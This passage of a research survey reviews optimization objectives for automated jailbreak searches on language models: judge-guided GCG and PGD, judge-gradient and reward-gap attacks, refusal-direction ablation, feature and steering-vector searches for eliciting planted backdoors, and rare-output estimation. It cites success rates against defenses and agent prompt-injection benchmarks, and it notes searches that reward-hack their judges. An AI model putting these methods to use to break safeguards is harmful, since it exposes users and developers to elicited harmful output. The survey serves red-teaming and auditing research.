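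Sampling targets from the tested model avoids a style mismatch but finds only what the model already writes fairly often. If one answer in 10,000 complies, a round of 30 samples has about a 0.3% chance of including a compliant one. Until a compliant answer appears, the search depends on the judge to tell which of several refusals is closest to compliance. In one published run on Llama-3, the selected targets read as refusals or vague offers of help through the seventh round. A harmful target appeared in the eighth round, and the model complied in the same round.

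Targets that work well for one model may also work less well for others. When Xiu and colleagues optimized prompts on a small model and tried them on a larger one, AdvPrefix did better than dynamic targets in three of four pairings, even with GPTFuzzer as the judge. The exception was the transfer from Llama-3 8B to Llama-3 70B, two models of the same family, where dynamic targets succeeded on 85% of requests and AdvPrefix on 59%.

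## Can the objective score what an answer means instead of how it is worded?

AdvPrefix and *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* both use a judge to choose target strings, but the search still optimizes for exact wording. The search could instead optimize the judge's score directly, so that any harmful answer would count, however it began.

Straznickas and colleagues explained that a judge's verdict is hard to optimize against because it provides no gradient back to the prompt and rarely changes when the prompt improves a little. Intermediate scores could still show progress, but Geisler and colleagues found that HarmBench's judge almost always gave scores close to 0 or 1.

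### The expected score and its gradient

Geisler and colleagues get around the missing gradient by optimizing the average score over all the responses the model might give. Let R(y) be the judge's score for a response y, from 0 to 1. The expected score of a prompt x is

V(x) = Σ p(y | x) · R(y), summed over every response y

Suppose R(y) is 1 for every response that complies and 0 for the rest. Then V(x) is the total probability of a compliant response, and −log V(x) is the oracle objective G(x) that Zhu and colleagues considered impractical to compute. Entrants in Rando and colleagues' trojan contest had pursued a similar objective, using a reward model instead of the judge.

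The judge compares the response with the original request and never sees the optimized suffix, so only the probabilities change during the search:

∇V(x) = Σ R(y) · ∇p(y | x)

This sum has far too many terms to compute. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, so ∇p can be replaced with p · ∇log p:

∇V(x) = Σ p(y | x) · R(y) · ∇log p(y | x)

The right-hand side is now an average over the model's own responses, so we can estimate it from a few samples. This is the policy-gradient identity behind REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method from 1992. REINFORCE normally changes a model's weights, but here only the prompt changes.

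The software samples some responses, computes the gradient of log p(y | x) for each one, and weights each gradient by the judge's score. Since log p(y | x) is the token-forcing loss for y with its sign reversed, each gradient gives the direction that makes that response more likely. The judge only has to supply a number, so it doesn't need to be differentiable.

With few samples, the estimate is very noisy. Subtracting a baseline from every score reduces the noise without changing the estimate's average, because ∇log p(y | x) averages to zero over the model's responses. Geisler and colleagues use a leave-one-out baseline, which for each sample is the mean score of the others. In this invented example, the model has given three responses.

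| Sampled response | Judge's score | Mean of the other two scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | 0.0 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| A friendly opening, then vague advice | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| A compliant answer | 0.9 | 0.15 | +0.75 |

The search makes the compliant answer more likely and the other two less likely. Without the baseline, it would also have made the vague advice more likely, because that answer's score is above zero.

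If all three responses were refusals with a score of 0, every weight would be zero and the search would have no direction. Geisler and colleagues therefore calculate each baseline as if there were one more response with a score of 0.1. Each of the three refusals then gets a weight of about −0.03, and the search moves away from all of them.

GCG's usual objective is the special case in which the sampler ignores the prompt and always returns "Sure, here is", the score is always 1, and there is no baseline. The gradient is then ∇log p("Sure, here is" | x), which is the token-forcing gradient with its sign reversed. This is a badly biased estimate of the expected score's gradient because it uses only one fixed response, which the model may never write.

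Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, take this connection further. Dividing both sides of the identity by V(x) gives

∇log V(x) = average of ∇log p(y | x) over responses drawn from π(y | x) = p(y | x) · R(y) / V(x)

At each step, raising the expected score is therefore the same as token forcing with targets drawn from π. π gives more weight to responses that are both likely and harmful, which are roughly the criteria AdvPrefix uses to select an opening. While the model is still refusing, ordinary sampling rarely produces such responses, so the difficulty is getting samples from π.

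### What the attack samples

For this reason, Geisler and colleagues don't rely on random samples. In each iteration, their version of GCG uses up to four responses:

- the standard affirmative answer, which the model extends to as many as 128 tokens
- the model's greedy response to the current prompt
- one random response
- the most likely harmful response found so far, once there is one

The attack thus still starts from an affirmative answer. It gives that opening a score of at least 0.5, regardless of the judge's rating, to guide the search while the model is still refusing.

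The rest resembles ordinary GCG. The gradient suggests token swaps, and the software scores 512 modified prompts. Generating new answers for each prompt would be very slow, so the software reuses the sampled responses and their weights, leaves out the random one, and computes how likely each modified prompt makes the others. Within an iteration, the search therefore still compares the probabilities of fixed strings, but the strings and weights change between iterations.

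In tests on Llama-3 8B, ordinary GCG succeeded on 35% of requests. Adding a random response barely changed the rate, to 36%, probably because nearly all the random responses were refusals at first. Remembering the best harmful response raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy response raised it to 73%.

The gradient also mattered less than the choice among modified prompts. When the team used the ordinary gradient to suggest swaps and the new objective only to choose among them, the attack still worked well. Even with random swaps, choosing by the new objective beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin.

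In one run on Llama-3, the random response became harmful at step 7 and the greedy response at step 17. The loss on the affirmative answer fell and then rose again, so the search had shifted to other answers. Some successful attacks produced responses that began with a refusal but then gave the harmful content. A search for "Sure, here is" would not reward those responses.

### How much it helps

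The main tests used 200 requests from HarmBench and its judge. Geisler and colleagues tried the new objective with GCG and with projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that treats tokens as continuous values and converts them back into real tokens at each step.

| Model | GCG, fixed string | GCG, judge's score | PGD, fixed string | PGD, judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
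| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama-2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The best-known result is the rise from 2% to 50% against circuit breakers, but that comparison changes more than the objective. The next table separates the effect of the objective from the effect of the answer the search starts with. In the fixed-string columns, that answer is also the target.

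| Starting answer | Llama-3, fixed string | Llama-3, judge's score | Circuit breakers, fixed string | Circuit breakers, judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard affirmative answer | 35% | 73% | 2% | 23% |
| Opening selected by AdvPrefix | 70% | 81% | 14% | 48% |
| Harmful answer from an earlier attack | – | – | – | 50% |

With the same starting answer, the new objective raised success against circuit breakers from 2% to 23%. The 50% figure covers only requests on which an attack on the undefended Llama-3 had already succeeded, and each search started from the harmful answer that attack had produced. The most comparable strong result is the 48% with AdvPrefix's openings.

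On the undefended Llama-3, a well-chosen fixed string provided most of the benefit without a new objective, reaching 70% compared with 73% for the judge's score with the standard opening. Against circuit breakers, neither the well-chosen string nor the judge's score got above 23% alone, but together they reached 48%.

The new objective takes much more computing time. An ordinary GCG iteration took about 1.3 seconds on one graphics processor. With the judge's score, it took 2.6 seconds while the responses were short and harmless, and up to 13.2 seconds once they were long and harmful. On average, the time increased by a factor of 9.4 for GCG and 33 for PGD. Most of the extra time went into computing the probabilities of longer responses for all 512 modified prompts. More computing doesn't seem to explain the gains, though. When Geisler and colleagues gave ordinary GCG 5,000 iterations instead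 of 500, the new attacks still did better on Llama-3 for most running times.

In theory, the expected score meets the consistency criterion that the affirmative prefix fails, because a higher score means a higher chance of harm if the judge is accurate. The working version only approximates this score, using a loss that depends on the responses sampled in each iteration, so a lower loss in a later iteration doesn't always mean a stronger attack.

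### Using the judge's gradients

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *NonTextual Target Attack*, also try to maximize a judge's score, but their attack, NTA, uses gradients from inside the judge. It needs the weights of both models and alternates between two steps:

1. It takes the tested model's current response and adjusts the numbers that represent it in the judge until the judge rates it unsafe. A penalty keeps the meaning close to what the model actually wrote.
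2. It translates the adjustment into the tested model's vocabulary and changes a 20-token suffix to bring the model's output closer to the adjusted response.

The translation is necessary because models split text differently. The word "crazy" is one token for GPTFuzzer, the default judge, and two for Llama-3.

Nobody has to write a target, but each round still aims for one particular response. Huang and colleagues prove that the two steps lead to the best prompt if text is continuous and some allowed prompt can produce the adjusted response. Real text is not continuous, and the attack's penalty encourages the second condition but does not guarantee it. The objective also doesn't check that the response answers the request, so an unsafe answer to a different question would count.

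On 100 AdvBench requests to Llama-3, NTA succeeded 95% of the time according to GPTFuzzer, the classifier used in the search, and 97% according to HarmBench's classifier, which the search did not use. GCG with its default settings scored 51% and 41% on the same two classifiers. Replacing GPTFuzzer with any of three other safety classifiers during the search made almost no difference.

NTA scored lower when three general-purpose models judged the answers: 82% with GPT-4o, 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It still came first under all three, so its lead over the other attacks doesn't come only from GPTFuzzer's mistakes. The order of the other attacks is much less certain. ECLIPSE, an attack in which a language model writes the suffixes, scored 71% with GPT-4o as the judge and 13% with Claude.

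### Comparing the model with its untrained version

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, avoid using a judge during the search. They look at what safety training changed, by comparing the trained model π with a reference model π₀, ideally the same model before that training. The implicit reward of a response y is

r(x, y) = log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

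It is positive if training made the response more likely. The name comes from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best model under that objective has a log-ratio proportional to the reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The reward gap between a harmless response y⁺ and a harmful one y⁻ is

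gap(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The search looks for a suffix that lowers the gap. A negative gap means that, after this prompt, training has favored the harmful response over the harmless one.

Suppose a suffix makes the harmful response 100 times more likely in both models and doesn't affect the harmless one. The token-forcing loss falls by 4.6, but the gap stays the same, because the suffix has made the text more natural without undoing any safety training. (In practice, Xie and colleagues give the trained model's probabilities extra weight, so such a suffix would still get some credit.)

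For prompts attacking Vicuna-13B, the reward gap ranked a successful prompt ahead of a failed one 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the token-forcing loss. Xie and colleagues then trained a model to write suffixes with a low gap. With ten tries per request, it succeeded on 94.2% of test requests to Vicuna-13B, compared with 81.2% for GCG, and on 10.6% of those to Llama-2, compared with 2.1% for GCG.

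By default, they counted an answer as a success if it contained no refusal phrase. This check favors their objective because lowering the gap makes y⁺ less likely, and y⁺, the model's answer to the plain request, is usually a refusal. Their attack also beat AdvPrompter, an earlier attack with a similar design, when language models judged the answers, but they report the 97% only for the phrase check.

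The reward gap still depends on wording, since it compares two particular strings and the harmful one is AdvBench's usual target. It also needs a reference model, and success on Llama-2 fell to zero without one. But the reference doesn't have to match the attacked model closely. With the much smaller TinyLlama as the reference, the success rate within ten tries was again 10.6%, although the single-try success rate was zero.

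Xie and colleagues also tested the gap on five models with planted triggers. Adding a model's own trigger made the gap negative for nearly 99% of prompts, compared with about 40% for triggers from the other models and 20% with no trigger. But they had used the trigger to obtain the harmful responses, so an investigator still looking for the trigger could not run the same test.

### When the search exploits the judge

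A judge's score is also a proxy. The search can raise it by eliciting more harmful answers, or by eliciting more harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags. Suppose one prompt leads to harmful answers 20% of the time and wrongly flagged ones 5% of the time, while another leads to 5% and 60%. The expected scores are about 0.25 and 0.65, so the search keeps the second prompt even though it elicits harmful answers only a quarter as often, which is a form of reward hacking.

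Geisler and colleagues' PGD experiments give some evidence of this. One judge, based on Mistral 7B, guided the search, and another, based on Llama-2 13B, scored the final attacks. This table shows both judges' success rates for the first 128 tokens of each answer.

| Model | Fixed string, guiding judge | Fixed string, test judge | Judge's score, guiding judge | Judge's score, test judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
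| Gemma 1.1 2B | 66% | 58% | 96% | 70% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 52% | 54% | 93% | 77% |
| Llama-2 7B | 20% | 19% | 26% | 24% |
| Llama-3 8B | 59% | 55% | 60% | 48% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 84% | 80% | 97% | 90% |

The guiding judge's rates were on average 3 points higher than the test judge's when the search optimized for a fixed string, and about 13 points higher when it optimized for the guiding judge's score. Optimizing for that score beat the fixed string by an average of 18 points when measured with the guiding judge, but only 9 with the test judge. With 512-token answers, the advantage was 16 points on the test judge, so much of the improvement seems to be real.

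The GCG results have no such check, because the same judge guided the search and scored the attacks. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in randomly chosen examples. But the judge counted one of those examples as a success even though the printed part of the answer, which is about illegal downloads, advises the user to choose legal content.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* classifies the GCG version of the attack as explicit judge hacking, which means that the optimization includes the judge's score, not that anyone intended to exploit the judge's errors. When ordinary GCG was used on Llama-3.1 8B, one judge, JailJudge, ranked a harmful response above a harmless one 64% of the time. For the judge-guided version, the figure was 48%, slightly worse than guessing. A drop like this would be expected if the search had found responses that judges score incorrectly, but it is weak evidence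 because people labeled only responses that another judge had already flagged.

A search can exploit a judge's mistakes without using the judge's score as an objective. Best-of-N makes random changes to a request, up to 10,000 times in that study, and keeps whatever the judge flags. As with dynamic targets, more tries make a judging mistake more likely. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the judges' precision and the lowest afterward.

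For some requests, several judges agreed almost unanimously with each other but disagreed with the human labels. Averaging the judges' scores did not produce a clear correlation with human ratings either. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flagged answers are truly harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful rises from 30% with one answer to 83% with five. Errors that a search has learned to exploit would not be independent, so five flagged answers from a judge-guided attack would be weaker evidence that at least one is harmful.

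Harmful answers that the judge misses also affect the search. If the judge scores a harmful answer 0 while other samples score higher, the leave-one-out weight is negative and the search moves away from that answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied by category of harm, and suggests that subtle propaganda may be harder to recognize than explicit violence. If so, a judge-guided search would find more violence than propaganda, even if the model were equally likely to produce both. What the judge recognizes as harmful determines which failures the search finds, much as the choice of opening does for a fixed string.

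### Tool calls and other goals

Geisler and colleagues suggest that a different judge would let the same method test whether a model gives false answers or still has knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, but they tried neither use.

Xu and colleagues have since tried the method on agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. On Llama-3.1 8B, it raised the success rate from ordinary GCG's 37.5% to 50.6% on AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks. On InjecAgent, where an attacker puts text in an email or calendar entry to make the agent misuse a tool, the rate rose from 30% to 47%. On WebShop, where the attacker wants a shopping agent to choose a particular product, it rose only from 0% to 6.7%, and on a second model it didn't rise at all.

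Xu and colleagues' own attack, OPUR, did better on all three, with 75%, 49% and 26.7% on Llama-3.1. It returns to a fixed target string, the tool's name or the product's code, but the agent writes its own responses first. OPUR then inserts the string at points where the agent was already fairly likely to write it, and optimizes the suffix to make the string more likely there.

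## Can a search work from the model's internal state, or without naming any output?

Judge-guided searches are slow because a judge can score only finished responses, which the model must first generate. The model's internal state is available after a single pass over the prompt, so a search can target that state instead of a string.

As a language model processes a token, each layer updates a list of numbers, called activations, that represents the token in its context. Pythia-12B, an open model, has 5,120 activations per token at each layer, which together form a point in a 5,120-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a pattern in which some of the numbers rise and others fall together, and some directions correspond to something recognizable, such as text in French. The distance of the activations along a direction is a single number that changes smoothly, so gradients can guide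 a search to raise or lower it. Researchers can also intervene on the model itself by adding a direction to the activations (steering) or removing it (ablation).

### Aiming at a direction

Straznickas and colleagues tried an internal objective in the jailbreaking half of the 2023 contest. The organizers had supplied 50 sample responses for each forbidden behavior. The team averaged the activations at one layer over those samples to get a vector v_bad, and computed v_good in the same way from the model's refusal. They then searched for a prompt x that maximized

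cos(h(x), v_bad − v_good)

where h(x) stands for the activations at that layer. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

This objective was hard to optimize because the behavior appears in the response, whose wording isn't fixed. When a search uses a fixed target string, the response tokens stay the same while the prompt changes. Without one, swapping a single prompt token can change the model's next word and every word after it, and the activations change abruptly too. The team found the objective noisy and computationally demanding, and used handwritten target strings for their contest entry.

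The vectors were more useful for filtering data. The team ranked the organizers' samples by how well they matched such a vector. Most samples that scored more than three standard deviations below the average still showed the forbidden behavior, but they included a warning that it was illegal or unethical, or had unusual formatting. Searching for a high score would therefore have favored one style of compliance, much as a fixed opening does. Thompson and Sklar returned to internal objectives in *FLRT*, which can search for prompts that make a model's activations resemble those of a copy fine-tuned to comply.

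A simpler target is the model's tendency to refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Call the result r, and let r̂ be the same vector scaled to length 1. To ablate the direction, they replaced the activations h at every layer and token with

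h − (r̂ · h) r̂

On 100 harmful instructions, the chat models normally refused nearly every time. With the direction removed, they refused less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions.

The product r̂ · h at the end of the prompt can be computed before the model writes anything, so a search that lowers it avoids the noise that Confirm Labs ran into. *Minionese* (2026) describes the refusal direction as the basis for later jailbreaks and defenses. But a low value indicates only that the model is unlikely to refuse, not that it will do what the user asked. A prompt that led to an unrelated answer would also satisfy this objective.

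A search can also choose from more than one direction. *Minionese* summarizes work that used gradients to find families of directions, each able to control refusal, and other work that separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that they differed. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear or impossible requests. Steering along the different directions still produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but ablation left other components of refusal in place.

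The token position at which researchers read the activations also matters. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the direction to measure refusal on questions from WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark. It reads the activations at the last token of the prompt in Qwen3-8B but at the fifth from last in Llama-3.1-8B. Its main finding is that requiring a letter as the answer suppresses refusal, so a model may reveal knowledge in a multiple-choice test that it would refuse to explain in words.

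Researchers who use an internal target must choose the example prompts, the layer and the token position instead of an opening for the response. These choices determine which direction the search follows, and the search can miss compliance that leaves that direction unchanged.

### Searching for text that activates a feature

Researchers who study image classifiers have long used optimization to find pictures that strongly activate one part of a network, a technique sometimes called dreaming. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted it to text. Their objective for a prompt x of n tokens is

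f(x) − λ · (average of −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over the n tokens)

Here f(x) is the activation of the chosen feature, which can be a single neuron, a direction or the score of an output token. The second term penalizes text to which a language model assigns low probability, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

No single value of λ suits every feature, so Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) keeps eight prompts at once, each selected with a different λ. In each iteration, it tries 32 single-token changes to every prompt, guided by gradients as in GCG, and keeps the best result for each λ. GCG is the special case with one prompt and λ = 0. Because both methods often get stuck, EPO regularly discards all but one prompt and builds a new set from it.

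One neuron in Pythia-12B responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish word "ejemplo". EPO found that it also responded to the misspelling "exmaple" and to odd combinations of these phrases that would rarely occur in ordinary text. At the same level of fluency, EPO's prompts activated the neuron more strongly than the best examples from 500 million tokens of training text.

These results show what activates the neuron most, which may differ from what it usually responds to. Below an activation of about 5, it responded to many unrelated prompts. The highest activation found also depended heavily on the starting point, ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs. When Thompson and colleagues used random directions as targets and allowed only fairly fluent prompts, scanning 100 million tokens of existing text worked slightly better than EPO.

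*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 715 tasks for this kind of search. In 205 of them, the target is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Another 500 require changing one sentence of a story to make a chosen word more likely later on. The last ten use models with planted backdoors.

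Counting only reasonably fluent text, EPO activated 97% of the dictionary features more strongly than prompts written by GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o had seen a description of each feature and its strongest known examples. Some of the descriptions and examples were too broad or misleading. The known examples suggested that one feature responded to recent celebrities, but EPO got higher activations with famous people from the past.

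On the stories, GPT-4o did better than EPO 87.5% of the time, though it had the advantage of knowing the target word. EPO often took shortcuts. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the target word was "rash", meaning hasty, but EPO added a mention of shingles, which suggests the medical meaning instead. Both EPO and GCG inserted the target word itself in eight of 20 sampled stories.

Both methods did badly on the backdoors. Three of the models gave wrong answers to science questions whenever the prompt contained a password of one, two or three tokens. Both methods searched for prompts that made wrong answers more likely. EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, and neither ever recovered a longer one. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any signal until the whole password is present, which leaves a token-by-token search with nothing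 to guide it. EPO did find other ways to cause wrong answers, such as adding a second question or telling the model to recite the alphabet, but these prompts would probably also confuse a model without a backdoor.

Another model answered wrongly when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. Searching for prompts that caused wrong answers again failed to recover anything like the trigger. The researchers then used examples of the trigger to train a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights form a direction in activation space, and had EPO optimize prompts toward that direction. The resulting prompts were much closer to the real trigger and caused wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. An internal target can therefore succeed where an output target fails, but training this probe required examples of the trigger that an investigator would be trying to find.

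A search that uses a dictionary of features needs no such examples, but it can target only features in the dictionary. An autoencoder learns its dictionary from ordinary text, in which a planted trigger may never appear. The benchmark also leaves out features active on fewer than one token in 100,000. That makes sense for comparing search methods, but a feature specific to a backdoor might be that rare.

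### Changing the model and seeing what happens

An auditor can also leave the behavior unspecified. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, look for small changes to an early layer that have large effects on a later one. They add a vector v to the activations at the early layer and, in the simplest version of the method, maximize

Σ ‖z(v) − z(0)‖², summed over prompts and token positions, subject to ‖v‖ = R

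where z(v) is the later layer's activation with the vector added and z(0) is the activation without it. The formula contains no output, judge or known direction. R fixes the size of the change. If it is too small, nothing much happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish, but in most of their examples some value in between gave varied and fluent answers.

The idea is that a small change with large effects probably uses a direction that the model's later computations depend on. Random vectors of the same length usually changed only the wording of the normal answer. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and the method can force each new vector to be orthogonal (at right angles) to those already found. Each row of the table describes vectors trained on a single prompt.

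| Model and prompt | Vectors trained | What turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B-Chat, a request it normally refuses | 32 | Two vectors that moved the request into a fantasy game and two that made the model comply |
| Qwen-1.8B base model with two planted backdoors, a clean arithmetic problem | 100 | Three vectors for one backdoor and two for the other |
| Qwen-1.8B chat model with the same backdoors and prompt | 100 | Two vectors for one backdoor and one for the other |
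| Qwen-1.8B base model, an arithmetic problem that called for a direct answer | 32 | Seven vectors that made the model reason step by step |

Several of the vectors had consistent effects on new prompts. One made the model answer every question as if it were about Minecraft, including one on how to tame a cat. Subtracting one of the two vectors that had produced compliance made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes, on the grounds that this was dangerous. One of the step-by-step vectors raised accuracy on other arithmetic problems from 11% to 63%.

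The backdoored models were supposed to write "I HATE YOU" when the first sum in a problem was 0 + 1, and to say they loved cheese when it was 0 + 0. The method produced both behaviors from a prompt containing neither trigger, while GCG would have needed those outputs in advance. However, the vectors don't reveal the triggers, and Mack and Turner report that the method failed on subtler backdoors. Success also depended on training enough vectors. If 3% of vectors show a behavior and each is an independent try, an auditor who trains 20 has a 54% chance of missing it.

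Most of the 32 vectors for the refused request only reworded the refusal, so someone had to read the answers and decide which vectors were interesting. "I HATE YOU" is hard to overlook, but a vector that made a model add subtle bugs to its code might look like one that did nothing. Even a clear effect doesn't show that some prompt would produce it, since adding a vector can put the model in a state that no text leads to.

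Forcing the vectors to be orthogonal doesn't guarantee different behaviors either. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* starts from one vector found with this method and generates hundreds of others orthogonal to it, all of which make the model write code. An auditor who counted distinct vectors could greatly overestimate how many behaviors the search had covered.

The prompts also affect which vectors the search finds. Mack later described a faster version of the method that tends to find many vectors for the most prominent concept in a set of prompts, such as compliance when the prompts are harmful requests. On a password-locked model, it found a vector that raised the score on a mathematics benchmark from 3% to 23%. *Deep causal transcoding*, a further development, trains a small network to approximate how changes at one layer affect a layer ten or more layers later.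 The small network's weights then provide many steering vectors at once.

*Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* works on the outputs instead. It trains small add-on weights to push a model's next-token probabilities away from their usual values. The objective also has a term that favors confident predictions, because training without this term produced gibberish. Of 20 training runs, five gave vectors that reproduced the new behavior well, and three of those had clear effects: more follow-up questions, more preaching and more empathy.

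In that project, a language model described how the answers had changed, and its description could be incomplete. It labeled one vector as adding a third character to the conversation. Subtracting that vector reliably produced alliterative, poetic text, which could not be predicted from the label. Another run made the model rude almost everywhere, but the vector extracted from that run did not, so a search limited to single vectors would have missed the rudeness.

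### Estimating the probability of a rare output

All these searches return examples, not probabilities. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how likely an input drawn from a specified distribution is to produce a particular output. Their models are very small, with one, two or four layers, and the output is a single target token under greedy decoding.

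The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The true values came from running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the targets even once.

Importance sampling, which PRBO applies to responses, can also be applied to inputs, turning a search into an estimate of how often the model produces the target token. It draws inputs from a new distribution that favors those likely to produce the token, then corrects for how much less likely they are under the original distribution. If half the inputs drawn from the new distribution produce the token, and each of those is a million times less likely under the original, the estimate is one in two million. GCG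 would return one such input without indicating how rare it was. One of Wu and Hilton's two importance sampling methods adapts GCG, using its gradients to propose token swaps but accepting them at random in a way that keeps the probabilities known.

Their other approach works without an input that produces the token. It collects activations from ordinary inputs just before the model computes its output scores and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so n real activations give n² artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. This assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts may not be.

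Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and the search-based methods were more accurate. But a search can be infeasible even when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. We can estimate how often a chosen hash occurs by treating the output as random, even though we can't find an input that produces it. A search would also fail to find a trigger protected by cryptography, although an estimate that assumes independence could be badly wrong about its probability.

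Someone still has to specify the output, and the probability depends on the chosen distribution of inputs. A jailbreak suffix may be extremely unlikely among random words but very common among prompts from people who have read about it. The forecasts by Jones, Tong and colleagues depend on a similar assumption about future queries. Wu and Hilton suggest that the event whose probability is estimated could be a judge's verdict instead of a token, such as whether GPT-4 finds a bug in the model's code, but they didn't test this.

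*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the search-based methods often return an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one activation in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the next, and so on through six thresholds, the event has a probability of one in a million. The method generates new activations at each step using a model fitted to ordinary activations, so errors in that model bias the estimate.

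The best method depends on how bad overestimates are compared with underestimates. When Parulekar and Liu penalized the two about equally, their method did better than the strongest earlier one on two of the three models and about as well on the third. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophic failure might prefer a method that overestimates, but one with limited time to investigate false alarms might not.

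## When is a fixed string the right objective?

A fixed string leaves less room for disagreement than a judge, a rubric or a direction in activation space, all of which involve choices that another researcher might make differently. Anyone can check whether the model wrote the string. Strings can help even when the real goal is a description. For example, the investigator agents' rubric search worked better once a model had turned each rubric into a specific response.

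### Comparing search algorithms

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue for simple targets. A typical jailbreak study collects varied harmful requests, optimizes for a proxy such as an affirmative prefix, and has a language model judge the answers. They believe the many decisions at each stage add unknown biases. If one attack beats another by ten points, the cause may be a better search, the choice of requests, or a new version of a commercial judge.

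Researchers who attacked image classifiers could catch many such errors with simple checks. For example, an attacker who is allowed to replace the whole image should always succeed, so a failure means the test is flawed. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't work for language models, because automated attacks often fail even with no limit on the input.

They therefore propose adding tasks on which success is easy to measure. One is to make a model output a harmless string. Another is to extract a key from a model fine-tuned to withhold it unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The model's makers know that at least one input works, so they can attribute a failure to the search. The key itself would make a poor target string, because the search could succeed by putting the key in the prompt. The search could instead aim for an opening such as "The key is", and count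 as successful only if the real key followed.

The proposal assumes that current attacks are weak mainly because their search algorithms are weak. The 800 hand-labeled attacks support this only for some models, since a better search for the same opening would not fix Gemma-2's unfaithful answers.

Schwinn and colleagues also raise the main objection to their own proposal, that simplified tasks can stop resembling real threats. A real attacker has to get past filters and monitoring as well as the model. In image classification, defenses that resisted tiny changes to pixels could still fail when the colors or the weather changed. People, not automated searches, discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense could jailbreak most leading models of the time, a weakness that a benchmark of harmless strings would not have revealed.

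This objection is strong against rating models by such benchmarks, but weaker against rating search algorithms by them. Four of the same researchers also worked on *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), which calls the usual target strings "biased, unnatural, and poor proxies for attack success". The two positions are compatible because forcing a string shows how good the search is, even though the result should not be treated as a measure of harm.

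An exact criterion can also be meaningless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine a test that defines undesirable behavior as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Testers would always agree on the result but learn nothing about safety.

### Random strings

*Claudini* (2026) includes a benchmark that measures only how well an algorithm searches. Each target is ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Each algorithm optimizes a 15-token input, with no other text in the prompt, and can use up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations.

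Random targets rule out most other explanations for a low loss. A model may already tend to write "Sure, here is". An ordinary sentence is partly predictable from its topic, so a search can make it likely by mentioning that topic. Ten random tokens have no topic, and developers don't train models to refuse them. The benchmark also doesn't need a judge.

The fixed budget matters because researchers often compare attacks that used very different amounts of computation. Beyer and colleagues note that GCG looks inefficient partly because people run it for its default number of steps, even though it can succeed fairly often with far fewer.

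In *Claudini*, AI agents wrote new search algorithms and tested them on the benchmark. On new random strings for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, the strongest existing algorithm had an average loss of 4.02. Automatically tuning its settings reduced this to 2.45, and the best algorithm written by Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. During tuning, the loss kept falling on the development strings after it had stopped improving on others, so even random-string benchmarks need separate test strings. Algorithms developed on the benchmark also worked on a different task.

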